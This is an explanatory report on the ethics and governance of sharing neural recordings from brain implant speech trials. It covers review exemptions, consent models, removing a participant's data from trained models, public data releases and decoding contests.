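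Researchers must get the ethics committee's approval before they change a study, so the committee can consider new privacy risks to participants. It should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. For example, the committee can ask what would happen to participant T15 if his recordings leaked, but the possible misuse of a decoding method on other people is outside its remit.

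### Whom the Common Rule protects

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher either obtains information through contact or a procedure and then uses it, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily tell whose it is. The same file can therefore be identifiable to the trial team, which holds the key to the codes, but not to a stranger who downloads it.

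Under 2018 guidance from HHS, the US health department, a team that collected recordings from people is doing human subjects research even if it later removes every identifier. An outside team that receives only coded data is usually not doing human subjects research if it cannot readily work out who the people are. One way to ensure this is an agreement that whoever holds the key linking codes to identities will not release it to the outside team while the participants are alive. An ethics committee does not have to review that agreement.

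These rules have two odd consequences. If members of the trial team help analyse the data or write the paper, the project counts as human subjects research, so an outside team that works alone faces less oversight than one that works with people who know the participant. The rules also stop protecting participants when they die. Many volunteers in speech trials have ALS, which is usually fatal, but their recordings can remain in use indefinitely.

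HHS recommends that institutions not let researchers decide whether their own work on coded data involves human subjects. This guidance does not cover FDA-regulated research, which uses different definitions.

### What the consent form must disclose

If a study collects identifiable private information, the consent form must contain one of two statements. The first is that the team might remove identifiers and then use the data for future research, or give them to other researchers, without asking again. The second is that nobody will use the data for future research, even without identifiers. The first statement need not mention machine learning, companies or public release. Consent forms from older trials may contain neither statement, because the requirement came with the revised rules that took general effect in January 2019.

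The Common Rule also requires researchers, where appropriate, to tell participants that their biospecimens may be used for commercial profit and whether they will share in it. The Code of Federal Regulations treats information and biospecimens separately, and a recording is information, so this requirement could apply to a piece of cortex that a surgeon removes for research but not to a recording from the same spot. A company can train a commercial decoder on that recording without the participant having been told that somebody might profit. Each committee can decide whether to require more than the minimum, including a warning about profit.

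### Why a downloaded dataset rarely needs review

T15's public dataset shows how little the definition of "identifiable" matters once data are public. His name is in the press, so a machine-learning team could readily find out whose recordings it has. Yet there are still several ways to avoid review:

- **The data may not be private.** Information is private if the person can reasonably expect that it will not become public, which is hard to argue after consenting to public release.
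- **Public data are exempt.** Secondary research on identifiable private information needs neither consent nor committee review if the information is publicly available.
- **Unlinked records are exempt.** The same applies if researchers record the information without identifiers, do not contact the participants and do not re-identify them.

A team needs to meet only one of the Common Rule's exemptions. The exemption for public data does not restrict the purpose of the research or what a model may infer, and only the exemption for unlinked records bans re-identification. The Common Rule may not apply at all to a company that pays for its own analysis.

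*Decoding the decoder*, by a team at the company Tether Evo, is typical. It used T12's public recordings, and its ethics statement says "no new human data were collected". The statement cites the original study's ethics oversight and consent, and adds that the team followed the dataset's licence and did not try to re-identify anyone. It does not mention a review of the new study, and US rules would not normally require one.

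The first committee's decision therefore governs every later use of the data, but the committee becomes less involved as those uses multiply. Annual review is no longer required once only data analysis remains, unless the committee decides otherwise. The institution must keep the committee's records for only three years after the research ends, so the record of why a release was approved can be lost while the dataset is still in circulation.

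The first decision may also involve little thought about participants' data. The Record's *As scientists show they can read inner speech, brain implant 'pioneers' fight* reports that J. Galen Buckwalter, who has 384 electrodes in his brain for a study at the California Institute of Technology, was surprised by how little thought the study's leaders and its ethics committee had given to the privacy, access and ownership of his data. Margot Hanley of Duke University told the outlet that the Common Rule leaves data sharing and retention to committees and consent forms, so a participant's protection may depend on one university's document.

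The materials from *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex*, a 2020 paper that used BrainGate2 data, are available only under a written agreement between Massachusetts General Hospital and the requester's institution. This additional check is a contract, not an ethics review, but it gives the hospital a chance to ask what the data are for.

The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to list technologies that produce identifiable information. Adding the analysis of neural recordings to that list would bring more coded data under review, but it would not affect public datasets, because their exemption already covers identifiable information.

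### Europe and China

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices governs implant trials. The sponsor applies in each member state where the trial will run and cannot start until the national authority authorises it, normally within 45 days of validating the application. Unlike in the United States, a trial is not approved automatically if the authority misses its deadline, and an ethics committee's negative opinion can block the trial in the whole country. The regulation covers device trials, so national law determines whether a team that later analyses the recordings needs ethics review. The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 comes closer to requiring review of later use. Researchers who want health data from hospitals and other holders will apply to a public body for a permit tied to a stated purpose, starting in 2029 for some kinds of data and later for others.

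China's 2021 regulation on medical devices requires the national regulator's approval for trials of the highest-risk class of device when the trials pose a relatively high risk to the body. If the regulator does not respond within 60 working days, the trial counts as approved. The bigger difference from the United States is in secondary research. Under 2023 measures on ethical review from four government departments, research on lawfully obtained public data or anonymised data can skip review only if it harms nobody and involves neither sensitive personal information nor commercial interests. On a plain reading, a university team that trained a commercial decoder on downloaded recordings would need review in China, while the same project could be exempt in the United States. The measures name hospitals, universities and research institutes, so their effect on a company working alone is less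 clear.

### Whether committees should review model training

In the United States, testing a new model in an investigational implant is one downstream use of recordings that already requires a second review, which the team must pass with the FDA. The agency reviews the device's safety and performance, and the people whose recordings trained the model have no part in that review. The FDA also has rules on changing a learned model after approval.

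The main argument for reviewing other uses is that the first committee cannot assess a purpose nobody has thought of yet. Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech performed above chance on inner speech. Recordings of attempted speech can therefore help build a model that decodes some inner speech, which a committee reviewing a study of attempted speech had little reason to consider. Hanley warns that data collected today could reveal things in ten years that are unimaginable now. A committee reviewing the later project would at least know its purpose.

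One argument against requiring ethics committees to review data reuse is that it would delay work that mostly seems unobjectionable. For example, *Decoding the decoder* reduced the phoneme error rate on T12's recordings to 14.3%, from 19.7% in the original study, without asking her for another session. Committees at different universities could also reach different decisions about the same file. They would have no authority over many companies and foreign teams, and could not recall copies that people have already downloaded. Participants may not want the extra barrier either. Buckwalter wants stronger privacy terms, but he also wants to share his data with more scientists and agrees with those who see sharing as a moral obligation.

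Requiring review of every project that uses the data is hard to justify, because the burden would fall mainly on careful university teams while the people most likely to misuse the data would escape it. A fuller review of the original release is much easier to justify. The committee could decide then which uses need fresh approval, such as attempts to identify participants or to infer things they did not agree to reveal. A licence can state those conditions, but enforcing them requires controlled access, in which someone checks each requester's identity and reviews the request before releasing the data.

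## Consent to data sharing and model training

A licence can limit what later teams do with a recording, but only the participant can agree to share it. Participants who agree to a recording session know who will be in the room and roughly how long it will take, and they can stop it. If they also agree to sharing, strangers can use the recording, perhaps for purposes they haven't thought of yet, and participants have much less power to stop that use. Ethicists call this secondary use, meaning use of data by a team or for a purpose other than the original one. The surgical risk mostly falls after the participant recovers, but the privacy risk can grow as decoders improve.

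Participants often give both permissions on one form. Buckwalter, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) participant who objected to his study's privacy terms, told The Record that the university had "given themselves carte blanche" and that he had to accept this to take part. He cannot get his own recordings. He needed a researcher's help to make a song whose beats follow the firing of his neurons. A project he had planned with a professor in Arizona may stall without the data. In 2025 Caltech was considering more specific privacy wording and giving him access to his recordings.

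The problem extends beyond one university. Mass General Brigham's *Strategies to Strengthen Data Privacy for Brain-Computer Interface Users* (2026) summarises a paper by Julian Sandbrink and Michael Young, who list "potentially conflated consent practices" among five gaps in protecting implant data.

### Four kinds of consent

| Type | What the participant learns | What later users may do | When a new use appears |
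|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | The study, the team and the purpose | Work within that purpose | The team asks again |
| Broad | That unnamed researchers may use the data in ways nobody can yet list | Anything the release terms allow | Nobody asks the participant, though an ethics committee may have to approve it, as in Canada |
| Tiered | A menu of recipients, data types or purposes | Whatever the participant ticked | The use goes ahead only if it fits a ticked box |
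| Dynamic | Current proposals, online, for as long as the data are in use | Whatever the participant allows at present | The participant gets a message and decides |

Specific consent gives participants the most control at the start, but it works poorly for pretraining, where one team may draw on a dozen old studies. Many volunteers with ALS will have died by then, so they cannot consent to the new use.

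Broad consent, given once for unspecified future research, is the usual choice for open data. Guides to data sharing advise researchers to ask for it routinely. They also advise against promising that nobody will share the data or that future studies will keep to certain topics, because either promise could block reuse.

Tiered consent has had some practical testing outside implant research. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies® (BRAIN) Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2023) describes two systems. iCONCUR lets patients choose who may receive their data, and iAGREE, an experimental system across several institutions, lets them choose which types of data go to which studies. Most iCONCUR users wanted to share their data for research, but their willingness depended on the type of data. At the same meeting, the bioethicist Amy McGuire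 presented a genetics trial that randomly assigned participants to one of three consent models and interviewed them later. Participants preferred different options, and nearly all wanted a part in the decision.

T15's team has set such a limit by releasing his prompted sentences and withholding his recordings from home. Another participant might choose a different limit, such as sharing all their data with universities but none with companies.

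Pooling makes such choices hard to honour, since a model trained on several people's recordings should be shared only in ways that all of them have permitted. If one of five participants has ruled out sharing with companies, no company should get a model trained on all five people's recordings. Archives can use a standard vocabulary called the Data Use Ontology to attach machine-readable labels to a dataset, such as "non-commercial use only". But recordings in public repositories usually come without details of the original consent, so a team that wants to respect participants' choices may be unable to find out what they were.

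Dynamic consent suits an implant trial while it is running, since the volunteers are few and see the researchers often. It works less well for epilepsy patients, who go home after a week or two and change their addresses. It also needs regular communication and strong governance, and it cannot be enforced on copies the custodian no longer controls.

A team need not use the same type of consent for every dataset. In *Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data*, Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues sort datasets into lower, medium and higher risk by how easily somebody could identify the participants and what sensitive facts the data could reveal. They suggest matching safeguards, including the approach to consent, to the level of risk. Long speech recordings from a publicly named volunteer would presumably be among the highest-risk data. Broad consent is easier to defend for a few minutes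 of finger-movement recordings from an unnamed epilepsy patient.

### What a form for model training would need to cover

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the Temple University Hospital collection of electroencephalography (EEG, recording from the scalp), which includes seizure recordings from more than 14,000 patients in the early 2000s. Developers have since used the collection to train several leading brain foundation models. One developer, the neuromarketing and wellness company Emotiv, combined the hospital recordings with its own data. Clinicians could not have explained this use to patients 20 years earlier. Intracranial recordings have also been used for training, as part of the more than 40,000 hours of recordings used to train a model called BrainWave.

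A form written today could at least cover the uses that are already common. The suggested wording in the last column is illustrative and does not come from an existing form.

| Subject | What current rules and practice provide | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | The US notice about profit covers tissue, not recordings | Companies may use your recordings to make products, and you will not share in the profit. |
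| Release of model weights | The Common Rule does not require a form to mention models | Teams may publish models trained on your recordings, and nobody can recall a published model. |
| Pooling | Guides to open data favour permission without limits on topic | Researchers may combine your recordings with other people's for purposes unrelated to this study. |
| Later decoding | Canadian policy requires researchers to explain what they know of future uses and risks | New methods may reveal things nobody can detect now, including words you did not try to say. |

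An archive's terms can determine whether a recording may be used commercially, whatever the participant intended. OpenNeuro, a widely used public archive for brain data, requires uploads under a CC0 licence, under which the owner gives up their rights in the data. A company may then use a recording to build a product without payment or credit. Hanley and colleagues expect firms to start collecting neural data mainly to license it to others.

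Weights are the numbers a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and copy the model. Weights can also reveal whose recordings were in the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's recording checks whether the model fits it unusually well. If it does, and the training data came from an epilepsy study, the attacker learns that the person has epilepsy. Hanley and colleagues note that researchers have shown such attacks on neuroimaging models and on EEG classifiers for brain-computer interfaces, but not yet on brain foundation models. No attack is needed to identify whose data trained a personal decoder such as T15's phoneme network, which learned only from his sentences.

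Later decoding of the recordings is the hardest thing to cover in a consent form. Data protection usually handles this through purpose limitation, which means a team collects data for a stated purpose and uses it only for that. Ienca, Fins and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* that current technology cannot separate the signals needed for one purpose from all the others an electrode picks up. Buckwalter joined a study of how neurons direct the hand to grasp. Some of his electrodes are in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in decision-making and inner speech, so the study's purpose is a poor guide to what his recordings contain.

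Limiting how recordings are used would therefore protect participants more than limiting what is collected. A consent form could let later teams decode the movements and words a participant attempted, but require a new request before anyone looks for silent speech, mood or signs of disease. Nobody would have to predict which of these will become possible. Like any conditions an ethics committee might set, this limit works only if access to the recordings is controlled.

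Consent forms are often vague even on basic points, such as where data will be stored. At one Toronto research institute, 128 active studies planned to share data for unspecified future use, 124 of them outside the institution. Only 11 of the forms named a specific repository, while 59 gave examples and 58 mentioned none. Most of the studies were about ageing and memory, so the forms for implant trials may be clearer.

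People with implants are trying to improve consent forms. Buckwalter and other members of the BCI Pioneers Coalition are working with Kristen Mathews, a privacy lawyer, on an addendum for the consent form of every brain implant study. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) records that a second group, the Implantable BCI Collaborative Community, is preparing a checklist for informed consent.

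### Withdrawing after a model has learned from the data

A participant who withdraws permission to share sets off a series of tasks, each harder than the one before:

1. The team stops adding new recordings to the shared dataset.
2. It deletes its own research copies, apart from records it must keep for safety or audit.
3. The repository takes the file down, so new visitors cannot download it.
4. Somebody contacts everyone who already has a copy. This is possible under controlled access, which keeps a list of recipients and which NIH may require for brain imaging and other data under a draft policy described in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH’s proposed human data access policy* (2026). After an anonymous download there is nobody to write to.
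5. Each team that trained a model on the data removes the person's influence from it.
6. Teams that adapted those models for other uses do the same.

The usual test for the fifth task is whether the model now looks like one trained without that person. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the full dataset, *D*ₚ the participant's part of it and *U* the removal procedure. For every set *S* of possible models, a certified method guarantees that

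$$\Pr[U(A(D), D_p) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus D_p) \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell the cleaned model from one that had never seen the participant. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one than under the other.

Retraining from scratch without the person's data meets the strictest standard for deletion. A design called SISA needs less computation. It splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only one shard's model. Approximate methods adjust the finished model directly. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) explains that these methods provide only empirical evidence of forgetting. A participant would have to trust that the team's tests were adequate.

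For implanted recordings, losing the data is a bigger obstacle to deletion than the computing needed to retrain a model. The speech model pretrained on human and monkey recordings is small by current standards, and its developers could train it again. But T12 alone supplied more than half of the sentences in the public datasets from her and T15. Ienca and colleagues warn that deletion can make models much less accurate and that companies may resist it for that reason. Developers in this field have a strong motive to refuse because there are only a handful of participants, and one withdrawal can remove half the training set.

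The small number of participants also undermines the methods that need less computation. If each shard contained one participant, deletion would be easy, but no model would learn across people, which was the reason for pooling the data. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* proposes training a base model on data that already have privacy protection, so that the guarantee comes from the data. With four or five people, any protection strong enough to hide one person's whole contribution would probably destroy much of the signal.

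No team appears to have published a case of removing a withdrawn participant's recordings from a trained neural model. The closest result comes from scalp EEG. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used a technique called LEACE to find and delete the directions in a model's internal features that let a simple classifier tell people apart. Afterwards the classifier could identify people no better than chance. Accuracy on the intended task rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets where earlier research had established a brain marker shared across people. This suggests that such tasks do not need features that identify a person, which is encouraging for privacy. But the models' weights stayed frozen, so every participant's recordings still influenced them.

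Outside neuroscience, *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) removed chosen individuals' influence from a model that recognises how engaged people are, to correct for unreliable data. It does not claim to erase that influence exactly. According to *Memory Undone* (2026), traces of removed data can survive in the correlations a model has learned and in anything others have built from the original model. In January 2026, the BRAIN Initiative's neuroethics group was still discussing in which situations people who withdraw could take their data out of a large model.

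A consent form should include only promises the team can keep. It could give the date of the first public release and explain that withdrawal before then removes a volunteer's recordings completely. If someone withdraws later, the team would delete its own copies, leave the recordings out of the next version of the dataset and any model it retrains, and ask known recipients to do the same. Because a volunteer's own decoder depends on their past recordings, they should also be able to end sharing while the team keeps those recordings for the device alone.

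### What participants and researchers want

Participants mostly favour sharing. A 2025 experimental survey included 52 people who had taken part in NIH-funded neuroscience studies covering a range of health conditions and technologies. It used best-worst scaling, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least important items from short lists to produce a ranking. Respondents gave priority to practices that would maximise the data's benefit to patients and reduce misuse. Most thought that fast research and privacy both mattered, but when they had to choose, two-thirds put research first.

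With 52 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around two-thirds runs from about 53% to 78%. This group is probably a majority, but a large minority would choose privacy, and broad consent treats both groups alike. Discrimination was the most common worry when respondents considered particular secondary uses. A consent form can include a warning about discrimination but cannot prevent it. Respondents were less concerned about sharing health information, including brain imaging results, than about sharing their online, spending and location histories.

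*Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* reports similar views from interviews with 16 patients and research participants. Thirteen supported sharing neural data with a company, and 12 supported sharing it with a government agency. Eleven had few or no concerns, provided that their privacy was safe and the data served research or care. A CC0 release guarantees neither condition.

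People's actual choices are even more one-sided. In the 33 studies at the Toronto institute that made sharing optional and had counts of the answers, 2,864 of 2,912 participants (98.35%) agreed to share. The rate was about the same for patients and healthy adults, and for opt-in, opt-out and yes-or-no questions. A rate this high could reflect strong support, or people ticking a box without much thought. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because most of Wexler and colleagues' surgical patients could not name loss of confidentiality as a risk.

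The 98% rate could also affect decisions about sharing old recordings. When a hospital cannot reach former patients, an ethics committee may have to judge whether they would have agreed. The rate supports release if the original consent form did not mention sharing, but not if it promised that the data would stay with the team, because those patients relied on that promise when they agreed.

*Researcher Perspectives on Data Sharing in Deep Brain Stimulation* reports interviews with 23 people who study adaptive, or closed-loop, stimulation. Most were committed to sharing data but shared it less widely than that commitment suggested. The researchers' concerns included participants' privacy, whether others could make sense of the data, ownership and control, and a lack of money and staff. They disagreed about whether neural activity is especially sensitive and whether mental health data need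 separate treatment. Of their concerns, only privacy is about protecting participants, so better consent forms alone would not lead to much more sharing.

### Sharing as a condition of taking part

Canada's national policy on research ethics, the Tri-Council Policy Statement, advises researchers to ask for consent to data sharing separately from consent to the study, so that people can refuse to share and still take part. Otherwise, people may agree to share only to get into a study that could benefit them, such as a clinical trial. Researchers can ask the ethics committee for an exception, for instance when the purpose of the study is to build a large shared dataset. The template from Open Brain Consent, an international project that helps brain imaging researchers obtain consent for sharing, no longer fits the Canadian policy because it makes open sharing a condition of taking part.

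The requirement changed practice quickly. Among the Toronto studies that planned to share data, 52% of those started before 2023 made sharing compulsory, while 80% of those started since then made it optional.

Supporters of compulsory sharing argue that optional consent damages science because other teams cannot reproduce a published result if some participants' data is missing. Researchers might then drop those who refused from the analysis so that the paper matches the public file, which wastes those participants' time. Even at the Toronto rate of agreement, a study of 40 people has a nearly even chance of at least one refusal. Canada's ethics panel replied that researchers don't need broad consent to give a journal the full data for checking during peer review. This can catch errors before publication, but outside teams find many of the rest later, and they would not have the full data.

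Both arguments are stronger for implants. A speech trial may have only one participant, and if that person refuses to share their recordings, outsiders have no data to check the result against. But that participant is also under more pressure to agree than someone having a brain scan, because the study may offer their only chance of speaking again. The Canadian exception is a poor fit for such trials, since BrainGate exists to test the safety of a device, not to build a dataset. Giving reviewers confidential access to the recordings would let them check the result without requiring participants to agree to publication in order to get an implant.

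Compulsory data sharing is easier to defend in research tasks with epilepsy patients, who give up much less by refusing to take part. The case for it is still weak when about 98% of people agree to share their data if asked separately. Compulsory sharing also hides how many people object, because those who would have refused either sign anyway or never enrol.

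## How recordings from implanted patients are published and reused

After a participant agrees to share, the research team decides where to archive the recordings, in what format, and which parts to withhold. US funders push teams to decide early. Since 2019, researchers with BRAIN Initiative grants have had to deposit de-identified data (data without names or other identifying details) every six months in one of seven archives the programme supports (Iyer, Maxson Jones and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAIN Initiative data-sharing ecosystem*). The data stay private until the first paper appears or the grant ends, whichever comes first.

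Three of the seven archives accept human intracranial recordings: the Data Archive for the BRAIN Initiative (DABI), the Distributed Archives for Neurophysiology Data Integration (DANDI) and OpenNeuro. The other four specialise in microscopy, genetic data or scalp recordings. BrainGate teams have put most of their speech data on Dryad, a repository for research in any field.

| Archive | File formats | Who can get the data | Reuse terms |
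|---|---|---|---|
| Dryad | Any | Anyone | CC0 (no rights kept) |
| DANDI | NWB or BIDS | Anyone, after an optional embargo | Set for each dataset; CC BY 4.0, which requires credit, for one set of handwriting recordings |
| DABI | About ten, including equipment makers' own | Account holders; the owner must approve requests for private datasets | Credit to the provider and the archive; some datasets need a signed agreement |
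| OpenNeuro | BIDS | Anyone | CC0 |

The table lists two standards. Neurodata Without Borders (NWB) stores the signals, electrode details and task events in one file that software can read without separate instructions. The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) sets how a team names and arranges its files. With either standard, a programmer can reuse code from one dataset on the next. Dryad requires neither, so a team pooling BrainGate recordings has to work through MATLAB and Python files with a separate set of notes for each. Teams have still pooled these recordings, though the work is tedious.

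An archive's rules can also clash with what participants agreed to. If a participant allowed sharing only after a review of each request, their data could go on DABI but not on DANDI, which has no permanent restricted tier. Iyer and colleagues list matching consent forms to access tiers among the system's unsolved problems. Data can also be copied between archives by design, as with OpenNeuro, whose datasets are all available through a second archive, NEMAR.

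### What T15's team published and what it kept

T15's recordings came out in stages, and the first stage contained no brain signals.

| Release | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | For 1,718 prompted trials: the prompt, the decoded phonemes and words, the duration and the network's phoneme scores. For 22,126 conversational sentences: the word count, the duration and T15's rating of how correct each was | All neural data, and the text of the conversations |
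| May 2025 | For 240 prompted trials with a 50-word vocabulary: processed neural features, sensor recordings of his remaining voice, and the trained decoders that synthesised speech | Raw neural signals, and further sessions that might overlap with a coming contest |
| Later in 2025 | Neural features for 10,948 prompted sentences from 45 sessions over 20 months | The text of 1,450 of those sentences, which the contest uses as its test |

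The first release, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues' *Data for: An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), lets outsiders check the published error rates because it includes each prompt alongside the words the decoder produced. They can also try a different language model on the phoneme scores. They can recount the ratings from the conversations, but they cannot judge whether the sentences T15 rated as correct were correct.

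For the second release, *Data for: An instantaneous voice synthesis neuroprosthesis*, Wairagkar, Card and colleagues (2025) withheld the raw signals "out of an abundance of caution". The published features omit the shape of individual spikes and the slower brain rhythms, so nobody outside the team can search these for information, whether for research or misuse. Size is another reason to leave out raw signals, since T15's 256 electrodes produce about 55 gigabytes an hour at two bytes per sample.

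The same release includes recordings from a stethoscope microphone and a motion sensor, which picked up T15's residual speech from the bone behind his ears. The researchers state that these behavioural data cannot identify him and that he consented to publication in the public domain. The first claim deserves more explanation than they give, since people can often recognise a voice, even a damaged one.

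T15 appears in at least two more releases. One is from the inner speech study. The other, *Data from: Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, contains only signals recorded from the same electrodes while he moved a cursor, with no speech. All five releases use the code T15, so anyone can combine them.

### Why prompted sentences are safer to publish than conversation

In a prompted session, the participant attempts to say a sentence shown on a screen. Somebody else wrote the sentence, so publishing it discloses nothing that the participant chose to say. *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 182 of the 265 blocks of sentences in T15's contest data came from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone calls. Most of the rest were common words or sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, with a few blocks of web text, standard test sentences and random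 words. One prompt that Boccato and colleagues print as an example, "i just bought a new house", could be mistaken for news from T15's own life.

Recorded conversation can cover any subject, including the speaker's health, finances and opinions of other people, and it involves conversation partners who never signed a consent form. A team could delete names from the transcript, but it would also have to read every sentence and guess which other details might compromise someone's privacy.

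Withholding the text is useless unless the team also withholds the signals, because anyone can train a decoder on T15's public sentences and run it on other recordings from the same electrodes. Even the phoneme scores would be enough to recover most of the words, so the 2024 release includes them only for the prompted trials.

A continuous recording of a session would capture whatever the participant said or thought between tasks, so it matters which parts a team records and publishes, too. Wairagkar and colleagues published only the "go" periods, in which T15 was attempting a sentence. Kunz and colleagues did not record between blocks of the inner speech experiments, while participants rested.

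Because of this caution, most of what T15 has said through the device is missing from the public data. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* reports 1.96 million words of home use. Even at ten words a sentence, the public sentences would total about 110,000 words. Outside teams therefore develop decoders for reading prompts aloud rather than for the everyday speech that people want an implant for.

Researchers who study listening can more easily avoid private content. For *Brain Treebank*, ten people with electrodes in their brains watched a total of 43 hours of Hollywood films. Its 223,000 words come from the soundtracks, so the text itself reveals nothing about the viewers.

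### Handwriting, attempted speech and inner speech

| Release | Participants | Tasks | Also in the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, 2021 | T5 | 1,000 sentences (43,501 characters) in attempted handwriting, over 10.7 hours | Everything the decoder wrote in real time |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | T12 | 12,100 sentences, plus single words, speech sounds and face movements | A language model and a trained decoder |
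| Inner speech, 2025 | T12, T15, T16, T17 | Imagined, attempted and heard speech, silent counting, and remembering sequences | Tests of an imagined keyword that unlocks the decoder |

Willett, Avansino, Hochberg and colleagues (2021) published T5's recordings as *Data from: High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, the smallest of the three releases. Zenodo has a second copy, and the speech models described earlier were trained partly on recordings of T5's attempts to write. A separate set of T5's handwriting recordings is on DANDI in NWB format, as Fan, Hahn and colleagues' *FALCON Benchmark H2* (2024). Its CC BY licence requires users to credit the dataset's creators, who are listed by name. T5 is listed by code, and it is hard to see how a licence could require credit for someone whose identity the archive is meant to protect.

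The team released four versions of T12's dataset between June and September 2023. According to the notes with *Data for: A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), the last version removed a block in which the neural activity was misaligned with the task. It also fixed an overlap between the contest's hidden test set and the public sentences, which would have let entrants train on some of the answers. Anyone who downloaded an earlier version and hasn't replaced it still has the faulty files.

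The inner speech release includes more than T15's conversation policy might suggest. Among its data are the silent-counting recordings, in which people counted shapes on a screen without being told to use inner speech. These signals are more sensitive to publish than the counts, which are hardly private, because other teams can use the signals to learn what unprompted inner speech looks like. Kunz and colleagues state that they obtained informed consent for data sharing, but not which uses it covered.

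### The Brain-to-Text contests

Two public contests use the prompted sentences recorded from participants T12 and T15. Entrants get neural features for every sentence and the matching text for most of them. They predict the text of the rest, and the organisers score the predictions by word error rate.

The first contest closed on 1 June 2024. *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (Willett, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that four entrants beat the organisers' own decoder on 1,200 hidden sentences from T12. The winner cut the word error rate from 9.7% to 5.8%. The organisers had planned to release the hidden text afterwards, but instead kept the benchmark open indefinitely. Teams were still submitting in 2026.

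The top three entries all used some form of ensemble. The winning team trained ten decoders separately, so that each made somewhat different mistakes, and had a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 merge their ten candidate sentences into one. That step cut the error rate from about 8.1% to 5.8%. The team also had its network predict pairs of neighbouring phonemes, because the mouth moves into a "d" differently depending on the vowel before it.

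The second contest, Brain-to-Text '25, used T15's sentences and ran on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. It drew 466 teams, according to Boccato and colleagues, whose company team came fourth. *Brain-to-Text '25* (Endemann, 2025) describes the contest's use in a machine-learning event at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In November 2025, BIT, the model in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, led the public leaderboard with a word error rate of 1.76%. Feghhi and colleagues give 2.21% for the same system.

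Other teams have since continued to report scores on both sets of hidden sentences. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest score for T15. In *MAS-BIT*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on both participants at once.

| System | T12 error | T15 error (public part of the test) | How it produces the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 9.76% | 6.67% | One network, then language models |
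| 2024 contest winner | 5.77% | – | Ten networks, merged by a language model |
| BIT, November 2025 | 5.10% | 1.76% | Several pretrained networks, merged |
| Feghhi and colleagues, March 2026 | 5.01% | 2.08% | Ten networks, merged |
| Feng and colleagues, October 2026 | 6.19% | 1.62% | One compact speech model and a large table of word statistics |
| Zhang and colleagues, November 2026 | 6.93% | 3.61% | One model for both people, with no outside language model |

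The top two T15 scores are 0.14 percentage points apart. In Feghhi and colleagues' tests, one method's T15 score varied by roughly 0.4 points depending on the random seed used in training, so the order of the leaders means little.

### How much more decodable the same recordings became

The word error rate fell by about half for T12 and by three-quarters for T15 between the baseline and the best later result. The recordings did not change, so all of the improvement came from the models and the other data used to train them. Some of it, though, reflects better prediction of the text rather than better decoding of the brain recordings.

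Feghhi and colleagues tuned their language model on the contest's training sentences. Without that step, error on the labelled validation sentences rose from 14.2% to 15.9% for T12 and from 6.4% to 7.3% for T15. Tuning fitted the model to the style of Switchboard, which helps on a test drawn mostly from Switchboard but would help much less with T15's conversations. Five of the 67 blocks in T15's validation and test data came from OpenWebText2, a web collection that was also used to build the standard language model for this task. Unless the organisers removed those sentences first, the model may have been trained on them.

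Phoneme error rate is a better measure of what the neural network extracts, because it is calculated before any language model is applied. Feng and colleagues report a fall from 21.2% to 13.2% for T12 and from 13.1% to 6.9% for T15. Boccato and colleagues measured the T15 baseline at 9.6%, which would make Feng's improvement 28% instead of 47%. The error rate fell with either baseline, so the recordings contained a good part of their information that the original teams had not decoded when they published them.

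Some of the improvement in speech decoders comes from training on other people's recordings. Boccato and colleagues reduced their direct decoder's error on T15's contest sentences from 10.2% to 8.7% by adding T12's data and the inner speech data to T15's. Pretraining BIT on pooled recordings cut errors on imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary by 39–45% compared with training from scratch.

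These gains increase the harm that a leak of withheld data could do. If T15's home recordings leaked, a stranger could start with decoders that make far fewer mistakes than the 2024 ones, and each advance in the contests would help them a little more. The teams were right to withhold the signals along with the text, and they will need to protect them for longer than they may have expected.

However, contest scores overstate the accuracy a person with an implant would get. Many of the best systems use the whole sentence's signals before choosing the first word, and an ensemble runs ten networks for every sentence. In Feghhi and colleagues' tests, a single network that uses only past signals, as a live device must, scored 8.1% for T12 and 4.4% for T15.

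### Who benefits and who carries the cost

Replication is the most solid benefit of sharing recordings. Feghhi and colleagues rebuilt the organisers' decoder and ran it ten times, getting an average word error rate of 9.71% for T12, against the published 9.76%, and 6.31% for T15, against 6.67%. Few claims about implanted devices have been checked this way by a laboratory with no access to the participant. The replication tested only decoding from saved recordings, so it doesn't show whether the system worked as described when the participant used it.

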